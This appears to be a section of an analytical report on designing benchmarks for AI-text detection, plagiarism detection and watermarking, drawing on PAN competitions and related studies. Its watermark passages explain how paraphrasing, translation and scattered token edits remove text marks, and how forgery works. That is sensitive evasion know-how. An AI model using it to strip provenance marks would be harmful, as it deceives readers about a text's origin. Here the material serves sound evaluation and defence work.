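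| Share of correct flags | For 50%, 10% and 1% AI text | Flags that are mostly wrong where AI text is rare |
| Unanswered texts | Separately for human and machine texts | Good results on easy texts only |
| Worst part | The lowest result beside the average | Weaknesses that an average hides |
| 95% interval | Redraw the texts of each part at random, with repeats, 1,000 times, and recalculate the score | Places in the ranking that chance could reverse |
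| Failed runs | Number of texts without an answer, and the rule for scoring them | Estimated scores that look like measured ones |

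## Revising a solved task and comparing results across years

A results table compares detectors from a single year. Once the best detectors score close to 1, organisers have to make the task harder, and a lower score the next year may then mean either a harder test or worse detectors. PAN's organisers have faced this problem in AI-text detection, which entrants nearly solved in its first year, and in plagiarism detection, which PAN stopped running in 2015 and revived ten years later.

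### Seven versions of the AI-text problem

For the first AI-text competition, Bevendorff and colleagues ordered seven versions of the problem by difficulty, so that they could start with the easiest and move up. In this table, A and B are two human authors and M is a machine:

| Step | Texts the detector receives | Who may have written them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two | A and M |
| 2 | Two | A and M, or A both |
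| 3 | Two | A and M, or M both |
| 4 | Two | A and M, A both, or M both |
| 5 | Two | A and M, A both, or A and B |
| 6 | Two | A and M, A both, A and B, or M both |
| 7 | One | A or M |

On step 1, a detector only has to decide which text looks more human. On step 2, it must also recognize when there is no machine text, but a clear difference in style still reveals machine text because two human texts always have the same author. On step 5, a difference in style can also come from a second human author, so it no longer reveals machine text.

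The advantage of judging pairs over single texts is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. The detector picks the right text in a fraction Φ(*d*/√2) of random pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the best possible threshold, it classifies a fraction Φ(*d*/2) of single texts correctly. A detector that gets 99.5% of pairs right has a *d* of about 3.64, so it would classify about 96.6% of single texts correctly. The same detector's error rate on the same texts therefore rises from 0.5% to about 3.4%.

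The 2024 competition used step 1, and the winner scored 0.995 on undisguised texts. The organisers had expected a harder contest, so in 2025 they skipped to step 7, and the winner scored 0.989. The two scores are not comparable, because the 2025 score includes disguised texts and the 2024 score includes a deduction for unstable results that the organisers dropped in 2025.

The best score hardly moved after the revision, but far fewer detectors scored well. Eight of the 30 submitted detectors reached 0.95 on the undisguised pairs of 2024, but only one of 24 did on the 2025 test, where the runner-up scored 0.929. The revision therefore made room for improvement again. Because the organisers skipped the five steps in between, nobody can tell which of the lost guarantees had made the first task so easy. Matching topics within each pair probably mattered little. When the organisers shuffled the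 2024 pairs so that the two articles covered different events, the test became barely harder for English texts.

The order of the steps helps organisers compare results across years. Any detector for single texts can also solve step 1 by scoring both texts and choosing the one with the lower score, so organisers can run new detectors on old pairs. Old detectors are less certain to work on new single texts, because some 2024 entries learned to compare the two texts directly.

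### Six kinds of human and machine authorship

The seven steps assume that each text has one author, human or machine. The second AI-text competition of 2025 dropped this assumption and asked detectors to sort texts into six categories. The table gives the share of each category that the winner and the organisers' baseline recognised:

| Category | Test texts | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
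| Written by a human | 34,509 | 63% | 43% |
| Written by a human, polished by a machine | 43,154 | 85% | 86% |
| Written by a machine, rewritten by a machine to seem human | 25,234 | 68% | 56% |
| Started by a human, continued by a machine | 22,802 | 74% | 15% |
| Human and machine passages mixed throughout | 12,500 | 95% | 88% |
| Written by a machine, edited by a human | 2,557 | 2% | 3% |

The winner, Macko, had an F1 score of 0.65, averaged over the categories, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. Macko also won the competition on single texts, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low score. The errors could also be harmful in practice, because Macko's detector labeled a third of the purely human texts as machine-polished.

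Detection was least successful in the last category, machine texts that humans had edited. The detector recognised 61 of these 2,557 texts and labelled 1,002 as human texts polished by a machine. Teams had few examples to learn from, since this category made up only 0.5% of the training data. But more examples may not solve the problem, because the labels describe how somebody produced a text, and the finished text may not show this. Part of the test came from a collection in which models had polished 300 human texts to different degrees, in some cases with an instruction to change only 1% of the words. A detector that calls such a lightly polished text human is marked wrong, even though the text is almost entirely human writing.

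The high score for mixed texts also needs caution, because all the mixed texts in the test came from a single collection, ALTA 2024, according to Bevendorff and colleagues' list of sources. ALTA also contained texts started by a human and continued by a machine. The published accuracies imply that the baseline recognised about three-quarters of these human-started texts but only about 2% of those from other collections, so it had probably learned what certain collections look like. Macko's detector recognised roughly 79% of the human-started texts in ALTA and 72% elsewhere.

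The most realistic part of the test consisted of 1,115 texts from the organisers' own work, such as emails, reports and replies to reviewers. No team classified even half of them correctly.

In their plan for 2026, Bevendorff and colleagues write that the competition had received many submissions but would not return, and they give no reason. The results would have justified a redesign. A new version could draw texts for every category from every collection. It could also replace the label "polished" with the share of words that the machine changed, which organisers can calculate from the two versions of a text. Detectors would then estimate this share and lose fewer points for small errors than for large ones.

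### The life cycle of the plagiarism task

The plagiarism competitions have a longer record because their organisers planned to repeat them for years. Potthast and colleagues divide the life of a task into three phases. In the innovation phase, the organisers introduce new data and measures, which usually contain errors that become apparent only when many teams use them. In the consolidation phase, they correct the errors. In the production phase, they repeat the task with few changes so that teams can build on earlier work and the organisers can benefit from the effort they put in.

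The first plagiarism task was in its innovation phase in 2009 and its consolidation phase in 2010 and 2011. The organisers had expected teams to search for likely sources and then compare documents in detail, but the teams skipped the search and compared every document with every other, even in collections of tens of thousands. Because the task did not test search as intended, the organisers split it in 2012 into text alignment, which entered its production phase, and source retrieval, which started a new cycle with a collection of about a billion web pages, too many to compare one by one.

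For source retrieval, the organisers used their 297 manually written essays in stages. They used 98 for training and testing in the first two years. In 2014 they used all 98 for training and another 99 for testing, and kept the remaining 100 in reserve. Because all the essays came from the same writers and the same procedure, a new test drawn from this pool used new essays but was still the same kind of test. The organisers also kept using a 2009 web crawl after a newer one had appeared, because the writers had taken their sources from the old one.

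Teams contributed eight corpora in 2015, and each reflected its makers' choices, which made the results harder to compare with those from 2014. Running the same detectors from earlier years on all eight corpora helps show which corpora are unusually easy or hard.

### The 2025 revival and its cross-test

When PAN revived text alignment in 2025, the organisers deliberately kept the old design. PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* page specifies the same input and output formats as the earlier tasks, and the organisers scored entries with the original scripts. This let them test new detectors on old data and an old detector on new data.

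The results differed sharply. This table gives plagdet scores, which penalise fragmented reports. The first four rows are entries and the last two are baselines:

| Detector | How it compares texts | New data | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukino | Word vectors averaged over sentences | 0.49 | not run |
| Foshan University | Meaning of sentences | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Chi-Zi-Zhi-Xin-Dui | Four measures of words and meaning | 0.42 | 0.01 |
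| Jrluo | Shared words, then a trained classifier | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Linq | Meaning of paragraphs | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 2012 baseline | Identical word sequences | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Greiner-Petter and colleagues say in their abstract that the old data came from the 2015 task, but they call it PAN12 throughout the results section, including the headings. The 2012 edition is much more likely, both because they use that name consistently in the results and because the 2015 alignment task had no single official test, as teams were contributing their own corpora.

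The organisers conclude that none of the methods works well when the data changes. The scores support this, but low scores can have several causes. Foshan University's detector matches two sentences if their similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold, which the team had set on the new training data. On the old data, only 3% of the text it reported was copied, so the threshold may have been wrong there. A fair comparison needs two runs on the old data. Running the detector as submitted would measure how well it handles unfamiliar material, and running it after adjusting the threshold on old training examples would measure how well the method itself works.

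Jrluo's score fell from 0.16 on the new data to 0.08 on the old for a different reason. The detector broke each old case into 3.7 reports on average, compared with 1.4 on the new data, and the penalty for fragments halved its score. It was almost as good at finding copied text on the old data, with an F1 of about 0.18 compared with 0.20. It found 10% of the copied text instead of 12%, but its precision rose from 53% to 98%.

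Most detectors scored below 0.6 on the 2025 data, whereas most 2014 entries had scored above 0.8 on the 2014 data. Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not say whether the new task was harder or the new detectors were simpler. Running the best 2014 detectors on the 2025 data would help answer this, but the only old program in the cross-test was the 2012 baseline, which looks for identical word sequences and was bound to fail on paraphrases.

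### How the task changed in 2026

The old text alignment format made the cross-test possible, but it required copied passages with a definite beginning and end, so the organisers replaced whole paragraphs in finished papers. In 30% of the plagiarised papers, they replaced 70% to 100% of the paragraphs. Real plagiarists rarely start with somebody else's complete paper and replace its paragraphs. The replacements were also fairly easy to find by comparing meanings, which is why nearly all the teams used similar methods.

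For 2026 the organisers wanted plagiarism that a language model had written from scratch. Their plan, published in February, included source retrieval and text alignment, papers from medicine and the humanities, and honest papers for which a detector should report no source. The actual task, described in PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), was smaller. It covered only source retrieval and used only arXiv papers. Every suspicious paper had at least two sources, so the test cannot show whether a system would recognise that an honest paper has none.

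*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* explains how the organisers produced the papers:

1. They chose 1,000 groups of related papers, leaving out near-duplicates.
2. A model merged the abstracts of two papers and shortened the result to about a third, so that it read like a single study. It then wrote a full paper from this abstract and both sources.
3. For three or four sources, the model merged the new paper with the next source in the same way.
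4. Four models each handled 250 groups, which gave 898 usable papers. The organisers removed about 30% of each model's papers by length.
5. Two other models scored the rest for recognisable traces of the sources, coherence and suitable difficulty. A third model then chose 50 papers from each generator.

Six teams submitted 26 runs. The winning team, JLP, scored 0.799 on the main measure, nDCG@10, compared with 0.553 for BM25. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. JLP searched for each sentence separately, by words and by meaning, and generated 200 practice papers to tune its system. Linq, the best system of 2025, scored only 0.391. Technical terms and numbers often survive rewriting, which gives a word search an advantage over comparing whole papers by meaning.

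Step 5 made the answers more reliable but the test less realistic, since a plagiarist has no reason to leave suitable clues. The organisers therefore built a second set with fewer controls. One model received three papers at once and wrote a new one in a single step, and nobody selected the results for traceable sources. The table gives recall at 10 and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on both sets:

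| System | Recall, main set | Recall, second set | MRR, main set | MRR, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP | 0.854 | not run | 0.976 | not run |
| Fsu-AIGC-Detector | 0.657 | 0.797 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| FosuAI | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| ENGsTF, with E5 | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.876 | 0.767 |
| ENGsTF, with BGE-M3 | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.912 | 0.700 |
| BM25 baseline | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.832 | 0.570 |

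The four submitted systems with results on both sets found more of the sources on the second set, but were less likely to rank a correct one first. The organisers suspect that the model used some sources heavily and ignored others or invented material, so that some papers were easy to trace and others impossible. The order of ENGsTF's two versions also reversed, so a team that had chosen between them on the main set would have picked the worse one for the second set.

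The organisers did not use the more realistic set for the ranking because they could not be sure that every paper in it still counted as plagiarism. Even the main set contained one doubtful case, a generated paper about digital health and mental well-being that was supposedly based on papers about turning stories into videos and about computer vision. No system found its sources. Checking by hand whether each source left a trace in the generated paper would let organisers keep realistic cases and remove wrong answers from the key.

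Neither the 2025 winner nor the 2026 winner has a result on a second dataset. In 2025, technical problems prevented the organisers from running Yukino's detector on the old data. In 2026, teams could submit either software or answers, and JLP submitted answers, so the organisers have no program to run on the second set or on next year's data. Organisers who want to compare years could accept answers from anyone but require a working program for a place in the official ranking.

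### Separating progress from difficulty

A comparison between two years needs four results, with an old and a new detector each tested on old and new data. The 2012 baseline and Foshan University's detector provide an example:

| | Old data | New data | Change from old to new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 baseline | 0.29 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Foshan University | 0.03 | 0.42 | +0.39 |
| Difference between detectors | −0.26 | +0.34 | |

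The new detector scores 0.26 lower than the old one on the old data and 0.34 higher on the new data, because each detector works only on the kind of copying it was built for. No single number can therefore measure progress between them. Comparing only the old detector's 0.29 on the old data with the new detector's 0.42 on the new data would suggest a gain of 0.13. A single figure would be reasonable if the new detector had been better by a similar amount on both datasets.

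When rerunning every old detector is impractical, organisers can get part of the same information from an anchor set, a fixed sample of secret test items that they include in every edition. If this year's detectors score higher on the anchor set than last year's did, they have improved on that material. If they score higher only on the rest of the test, the rest may have become easier.

PAN's 2025 AI-text competition had something close to an anchor. Bevendorff and colleagues reused 272 human and 273 machine texts from the unpublished 2024 test and scored them as a separate part. On average across all detectors, this part was the fourth hardest of 11, after the two sets of disguised essays and the ELOQUENT texts. In 2024, when detectors saw these articles in pairs, the best made almost no mistakes. In 2025 they had to judge each text alone, which may explain much of the difference, but the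 detectors were also new, and this part had nearly equal numbers of human and machine texts, so a detector gained less from flagging nearly everything.

A sample of that size is large enough for a rough comparison. If two detectors disagree on 10% of the texts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.10/545), or 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 texts, it is 1.0 percentage point. The anchor should not count towards the ranking, because counting it would reward detectors for recognising outdated models.

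Organisers have to replace an anchor as it becomes dated and its contents gradually leak. They can use each anchor for about three years and, in its final year, run the same detectors on both it and its replacement. Each replacement adds some uncertainty to comparisons across years. If each one adds a standard error of one point, a comparison across three replacements has a standard error of √3, or about 1.7 points.

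### Permanent baselines and version numbers

Running an unchanged baseline in every edition is another way to measure a change in difficulty. Binoculars scored 0.928 on PAN's undisguised pairs in 2024 and 0.863 on its single texts in 2025, but the organisers had replaced the language model inside it, Falcon, with Llama 3.1. On the same 2024 pairs, Binoculars scored 0.873 with Mistral in place of Falcon, so changing the model inside a baseline can move its score by almost as much as the whole difference between the two years. The compression baseline had changed too. In 2024 it compared the two halves of each text because the organisers expected machine texts to be more uniform.

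A benchmark needs two kinds of permanent baseline. A frozen one keeps the same program, language model and threshold, so any change in its score comes from a change in the test. The other keeps the same method but is retrained on each year's training data, so its lead over a frozen copy shows how much the new data help. PAN made a good start by reusing its 2025 baseline package in the 2026 AI-text task.

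Version numbers tell readers which scores belong together. PAN (2026) published the test data of the 2026 plagiarism task as "Version v1", and a practice set carries its date in its name. Small slips show why such labels matter. On the page for the 2025 plagiarism task, the heading above the results says 2026. The 2026 page gives Linq a reciprocal rank of 0.689, while the overview gives 0.699. Organisers can connect the version number to a rule about old scores:

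| Change | Example from PAN | What happens to old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correction that affects no answer | Wrong year in a heading | They stay valid |
| Corrected items or answers | Invalid queries in the second plagiarism set of 2026 | Rerun the stored detectors and publish both results |
| New data for the same problem | New AI models in the test | Compare only through the anchor and frozen baselines |
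| New problem | From pairs to single texts, or from text alignment to source retrieval | Start a new series |

Every text also needs an identifier that stays the same when organisers reuse the text. PAN warns entrants that its AI-text data overlap with the previous year's. Without stable identifiers, a team that combines the two years of data could train and validate on the same text.

### How much to keep constant

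The strongest reason to change a task is that a precise comparison across years is worthless if the old problem no longer matters. A detector that is five points better at finding shuffled words from 2012 may be useless against text from a language model. But every new design brings new errors, as the corrected results of 2026 show, and frequent changes leave teams no time to build on what they learned.

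Comparing results across years requires more than keeping the same task definition. Bevendorff and colleagues say PAN's long-running task on changes of author will keep its definition in 2026 so that years can be compared and improvements followed. But the same plan replaces the data with fan fiction. A higher score could then come from better detectors or from stories in which the changes are easier to see. Organizers could tell which only by running old detectors on the new data, testing new detectors on the old data, or keeping frozen baselines.

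For most benchmarks, it is reasonable to keep about a fifth of the test as an anchor and let the rest follow current practice. If preserving a format for comparison forces organisers to create unrealistic cases, as text alignment did in 2025, it is better to run the old test once more beside the new one and then end the series. The 2026 plagiarism task resembles the source retrieval task of 2012 to 2015, but searching 100,000 scientific papers is so different from searching a billion web pages that its scores belong in a new series.

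### Retiring a task

The number of teams that enter a task is a poor guide to when it should end. PAN ended its task on six kinds of authorship after 22 teams entered in 2025, but continued its plagiarism task, which attracted four. It also paused its text detoxification task, in which programs rewrite abusive messages politely. The organisers considered that task quite successful but wanted time to analyse what they had learned.

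A better reason to stop or redesign a task is that simple baselines come close to the best systems. Another is that most of the leaders' remaining mistakes come from errors in the answer key, which organisers can check by reading 50 of the items that all the top systems got wrong. A third is that experts cannot agree on the labels from the text alone, which may well be true of some of the six kinds of authorship.

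Organisers then have to decide what to do with the test data. After the competition on six kinds of authorship, they published the answers and kept the submission page open so that researchers could follow later progress. Publishing the answers makes the data useful for training, but later entrants can look them up, so their scores do not belong in the same ranking as the official ones. The unpublished 2024 news articles remained usable as a test a year later. Organisers retiring a task can serve both purposes by dividing the items at random, publishing one half with its answers, and keeping the other half sealed together with the detectors that have already run on it.

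## Applying the design to watermarks and other provenance signals

In a watermark test, the system being tested marks a text, the organisers alter it, and the same system then has to find its own mark. The organisers can establish the right answers more easily than in style detection, because they know which texts went through the marking program and don't have to rely on what authors tell them. But the system may miss a mark either because the mark was too weak from the start or because the alteration destroyed it.

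Most text watermarks take effect while a language model is writing. At many points, several next words would work equally well, and the model normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that in a watermarked text, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. A detector that has the key can check how often the text contains the words the key would have selected. Some matches occur by chance, but far more than chance would produce over several hundred words is strong evidence of a watermark. The key can't affect the choice where only one word is right, as after "2 + 2 =", so short factual answers and computer code carry a weak watermark or none.

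### PAN's 2026 watermarking task

PAN's task starts from finished political speeches, so a program has to change existing wording to add a watermark. Bevendorff and colleagues chose this form because such a watermark could authenticate any text, including one written by a person. The organisers run each program on hidden speeches, then automatically alter the watermarked versions, some lightly and some heavily. They run the program again to see which speeches it labels as watermarked. The sandbox keeps nothing between the two runs, so a program can't save the speeches and recognise them later.

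The main score is called Text Watermarking Fidelity (TWF):

TWF = balanced accuracy × max(BLEU, BERTScore)

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the marked texts that the detector finds and the unmarked texts that it clears. BLEU measures how much of the original's exact wording survives in the marked version, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning. PAN (2026) lists seven entries from five teams, along with a baseline called KGW, an early watermark that favours a secret "green list" of words:

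| Entry | Balanced accuracy | BLEU | BERTScore | TWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeyang | 0.824 | 0.948 | 0.992 | 0.818 |
| aimoment, first entry | 0.785 | 0.904 | 0.988 | 0.775 |
| team | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.987 | 0.762 |
| JRC-GENESIS, first entry | 0.785 | 0.642 | 0.969 | 0.761 |
| aimoment, second entry | 0.753 | 0.789 | 0.975 | 0.734 |
| alex-csed-3n | 0.819 | 0.071 | 0.887 | 0.727 |
| JRC-GENESIS, second entry | 0.720 | 0.572 | 0.952 | 0.686 |
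| KGW baseline | 0.720 | 0.014 | 0.880 | 0.633 |

PAN's conference programme listed the task overview for 23 September 2026, followed by talks from aimoment and JRC-GENESIS. Both talk titles mention synonym substitution as the method, and JRC-GENESIS's title also mentions signals in the sentence structure.

A program that returned every speech unchanged and called all of them marked would score 0.5, so that is the effective baseline. The winner got a little under two-thirds of the way from there to a perfect score. Heavy rewriting brought no visible advantage. The entry by alex-csed-3n replaced nearly all the original wording but recognised its marks slightly less well than the winner, which changed very little.

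BLEU never affected the ranking, because BERTScore was higher for every entry. A program therefore loses little of its score for rewording a whole speech, as long as the meaning stays close. The organisers wanted the watermarks to be inconspicuous, but neither measure tests whether a reader would notice something odd, such as a rare synonym in a plain sentence.

The leaderboard also leaves out false positive rates. The winner's balanced accuracy of 0.824 could mean that it found 65% of the marks with no false alarms, or that it found all of them but wrongly flagged 35% of the unmarked speeches. PAN's scoring program outputs the counts needed to calculate false positive rates, so the organisers could easily add them.

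The task description mentions alterations only for the marked speeches. If the unmarked speeches were left intact, a detector could score well by detecting the alterations rather than the mark. The safe design is to apply the same alterations to unmarked copies of the same speeches.

### Alterations that remove a text watermark

PAN's leaderboard combines all the alterations into one figure per entry, so it doesn't show which alteration did the most damage. It also has no separate result for unaltered speeches, which would show how many watermarks were too weak to begin with.

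*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google developed and Anthropic adapted for Claude, against synonym substitution, rearranged passages, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Detection accuracy dropped sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. Anthropic, however, expects its version to survive light editing in most cases. Both can be true if "light editing" means a few scattered corrections, since a paraphrase changes almost every sentence.

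Scattered changes do so much harm because SynthID-Text calculates the favoured choice at each position from the four preceding tokens (words or pieces of words). Replacing one token therefore spoils the evidence at its own position and at the next four. Changing every fifth token spoils the evidence at every position, although 80% of the text stays the same. With the same edits, a watermark that uses only one preceding token would lose the evidence at about 40% of positions. Organisers should therefore report how many words an alteration changes and how those changes are spread through the text, as well as the alteration's name.

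Watermark detection depends on the length of the text, even when nobody has altered it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. At a false positive rate of 1%, their detector found 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, it was hardly better than guessing. A watermark's detection rate therefore means little unless the length and type of text are reported with it.

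### Attackers as participants in "Erasing the Invisible"

A competition at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, reversed the roles by having teams try to remove invisible watermarks from the organisers' images without spoiling the pictures. Its two tracks, "black-box" and "beige-box", differed in how much the attackers knew about the watermark. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by Ding, An and colleagues, reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while keeping image quality high.

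The NeurIPS competition was a much harsher test than PAN's. PAN's alterations are fixed programs that cannot adapt to a particular watermark. The NeurIPS teams received feedback during the competition and submitted an average of about nine times each, so they could keep whatever worked. The 89% therefore describes what skilled attackers can do with repeated feedback. Someone with one attempt and no access to a detector would probably do worse.

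NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* (2024) used human judges to select the winners because the organisers expected some teams to exploit the automatic quality measures. Teams also had to hand over their methods and code to be eligible for a prize. A text competition could combine both designs by having one group of teams submit watermarks and another try to remove them, while the organisers apply fixed alterations so that results can be compared from year to year.

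### Tests of signed metadata

C2PA, also called Content Credentials, is an industry standard for signed metadata that records how a generator made a file. The signature leaves little room for statistical error, but the record helps nobody if the generator doesn't write it, a platform deletes it on upload, or the platform never shows it to users. Tests therefore have to follow a file from generation through upload to what users see.

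In October 2025, the online publication Indicator tested five large platforms with 516 posts of AI-made images and videos. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports on a second round in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since the first round.

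A label rate alone doesn't show why labels are missing. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the news media standards body IPTC, describes images from Meta AI that Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them with a kind of metadata that the other platforms apparently don't check. An organiser can separate such causes by inspecting the file before upload and again after download, and noting whether a label appeared on the platform.

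Credentials are also still rare. A crawl described in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence of where an image came from.

### Which practices carry over

PAN already uses hidden alterations, and they carry over directly to watermark tests. Keeping them hidden may matter more for watermarks than for style detectors, because a team that knows the alterations can choose a mark they don't affect. For instance, if the organisers replace words with synonyms, a mark in the sentence structure may survive. For images, the fixed part of the test should contain changes users make every day. EBU Spotlight (2026) mentions a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping, and a photograph of a screen that Google's detector missed.

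Quality checks carry over too, but they must cover both the marked text, which has to be good enough for its author to publish, and the altered text, which has to be good enough for an attacker to use. PAN's score covers only the marked text. Nemecek and colleagues show how to judge the marked text's quality fairly when the watermark is added during generation. For each of 500 prompts, they produced one marked and one unmarked answer with the same random seed, then a second unmarked answer with another seed to measure how much ordinary answers differ. The watermark changed the prose no more than a new seed did. On programming problems, the watermark lowered one model's solve rate by 3.1 percentage points and did not lower the other's.

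The use of held-out generators needs more adjustment for watermarks. A watermark detector doesn't learn a model's style, so a new generator is less likely to cause errors than a new kind of text or a new model that rewrites the marked text. Organisers should therefore hold out a type of text, such as code or a second language, and paraphrase the marked texts with a model released after the submission deadline.

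Archived systems are just as valuable for watermarks, provided the archive contains the marking program, the detector and the key. Organisers can then test a 2026 watermark against a 2028 paraphraser. They cannot archive the platforms that handle signed metadata, because other companies own them, but they can keep a fixed set of files and upload it again every six months. Indicator's two rounds used different numbers of posts, so the improvement between them would be easier to trust if both had used the same set.

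### Secret keys and very low false positive rates

Companies promote watermarks partly because a statistical test can keep false alarms very rare. To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, an organiser needs a lot of clean text, meaning text without the mark. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance that *n* independent clean texts produce no false alarm is 0.999^*n*. It falls to 5% at

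*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

If a detector raises no false alarms on about 3,000 clean texts, the organiser can claim with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The same claim requires about 4,750 texts if there is one false alarm and about 6,300 if there are two.

With a sample of 3,000 texts, a good detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.02% would raise at least one false alarm, and so fail, 45% of the time. With 10,000 texts, the organiser can allow up to four false alarms at the same confidence, and this detector would pass about 95% of the time.

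Texts known to have no watermark are much easier to find than texts known to be written by people. Anything published before a company began marking its output is free of that company's watermark, whoever wrote it, and an organiser can generate more with an open model that has no watermark. But results from such a sample apply only to the kinds of text it contains and to the watermark key in use.

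The key matters because many watermarks guarantee their false positive rate only as an average over all possible keys, while a company may use a single key for all its texts. If 90% of keys never flag an unmarked text and the other 10% flag one in ten, the average is the promised 1%, but a company using one of those other keys wrongly flags 10% of unmarked texts. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 keys on up to 10,000 unmarked items per data set to see how often this happens. The nominal false positive rate was 1%, and a key counted as bad if its actual rate exceeded 1.5%. For the KGW watermark, the average rate never exceeded 0.90%, yet 14.7% of keys were bad on the worst data set. A key can be bad because its green list happens to contain many common word pairs, which makes ordinary human prose look marked.

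A company can instead set the threshold for its own key on a sample of clean text. Dao and colleagues did this for a version of SynthID-Text's detector, using 10,000 web passages. No key was bad on similar web text, but every key was bad on Python code, where the average key flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. They suspect the companies use this version of the detector but could not confirm it.

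They recommend a stricter threshold, which needs no clean sample. If the average rate over all keys is at most *a* × *b*, then at most a share *b* of the keys can have a rate above *a*, since more would push the average over the limit. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5%, the detector has to run at 0.0025% instead of 1%. No key was bad at this setting in any of their data sets. On passages of 1,000 tokens, the detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for KGW, but from 99.4% to 89.4% for another watermark, GaussMark. The loss is greater on short passages. The method doesn't work for SynthID-Text's calibrated detector because that detector has no theoretical guarantee to build on.

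A benchmark can test this by requiring programs to accept a key as input. The organisers then draw the keys and reuse the same clean texts for each. If one key in ten is bad, a test with one key has a 90% chance of including no bad keys, compared with about 4% for a test with 30 keys.

### Vendors who keep their detectors private

Outsiders can't run these tests on many of the watermarks people encounter. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, from a technical report because its detector isn't public. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would soon offer a detection service. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* (2026) describes a public checking tool for images and audio. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of 13 providers of image, video and audio generators had no dedicated public detector when EU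 and Californian transparency rules took effect on 2 August. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

Organisers need only a public detector for a basic test. They can generate watermarked texts through the ordinary product, alter them, and submit them to the detector together with unwatermarked ones. They learn more if the detector returns a score instead of a verdict, because they can then compare systems at the same false positive rate. Nemecek and colleagues also ask vendors for matched outputs with and without the watermark, since users can't switch it off.

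One good argument for restricting access to a detector is that attackers can use it too. The NeurIPS teams had feedback on their attempts, and a public detector gives everyone the same help. A reasonable compromise is to give accredited testers scores and everybody else a limited number of yes-or-no answers. But no outside test can settle whether a vendor uses one key for everyone or a different key for each customer, which would let it trace texts to customers. Settling that requires an audit of how the vendor manages its keys.

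### Unmarked texts and forged marks

A negative result from a watermark detector doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may come from another company's model or from an older model without a watermark, or it may be a marked text that somebody has paraphrased. A benchmark should therefore include unmarked AI texts as a separate group and never count them as human. Suppose 60% of the AI texts in circulation carry a mark when they leave the generator, and a detector still finds 90% of those marks after the usual alterations. The detector then recognises 54% of all AI texts, which is the figure a teacher or an editor needs.

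Anthropic says that a positive result from its watermark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. *Watermarking* (2026) adds that the mark doesn't identify who submitted or endorsed the text. Organisers can measure the effect of editing by asking a model that watermarks its output to edit human texts to different degrees, then reporting how much of a text it changed before the detector flagged it.

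Forgery is a more serious problem for the scoring. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) warns that when a mark survives heavy editing, a third party can change what the text says and still have it look like the provider's own work. Nobody can forge the signature on signed metadata, but anyone can remove it. A score such as PAN's rewards survival under every alteration, so it may favour watermarks that make this kind of forgery easy.

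Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* treats resistance to forgery as a separate criterion but leaves its importance open. A test should probably include it wherever a mark could serve as evidence against a person or a company. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) proposes watermarks meant to stop attackers from producing marked text that is far from anything the model wrote. A benchmark could test such a claim with two sets. In the first, attackers insert a few harmful sentences into a genuine marked text. In the second, they study many marked examples, then write a new text and try to imitate the mark. The benchmark should report the detector's results on each set separately, because the detector may find even a sound watermark in the first set, where the model wrote most of the words.

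### Watermarks and the turnover of models

The strongest argument for watermarks is that their detectors, unlike style detectors, should not go out of date when new models appear. A watermark detector looks for word choices that depend on a key, and a company can use the same key and method for its next model. In principle, a detector from 2026 could recognise text from that company's 2028 models without retraining, however much the style had changed.

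Critics reply that this works only for generators whose makers cooperate. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. But a person who wants to avoid detection can run an open model without a watermark, or use one to paraphrase a marked text, so watermarks are better suited to tracing ordinary use than to catching people who try to hide it. Style detectors remain useful for text without a readable watermark. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) found that style detectors did better on short texts, while watermark detectors held up better when an attacker replaced individual words.

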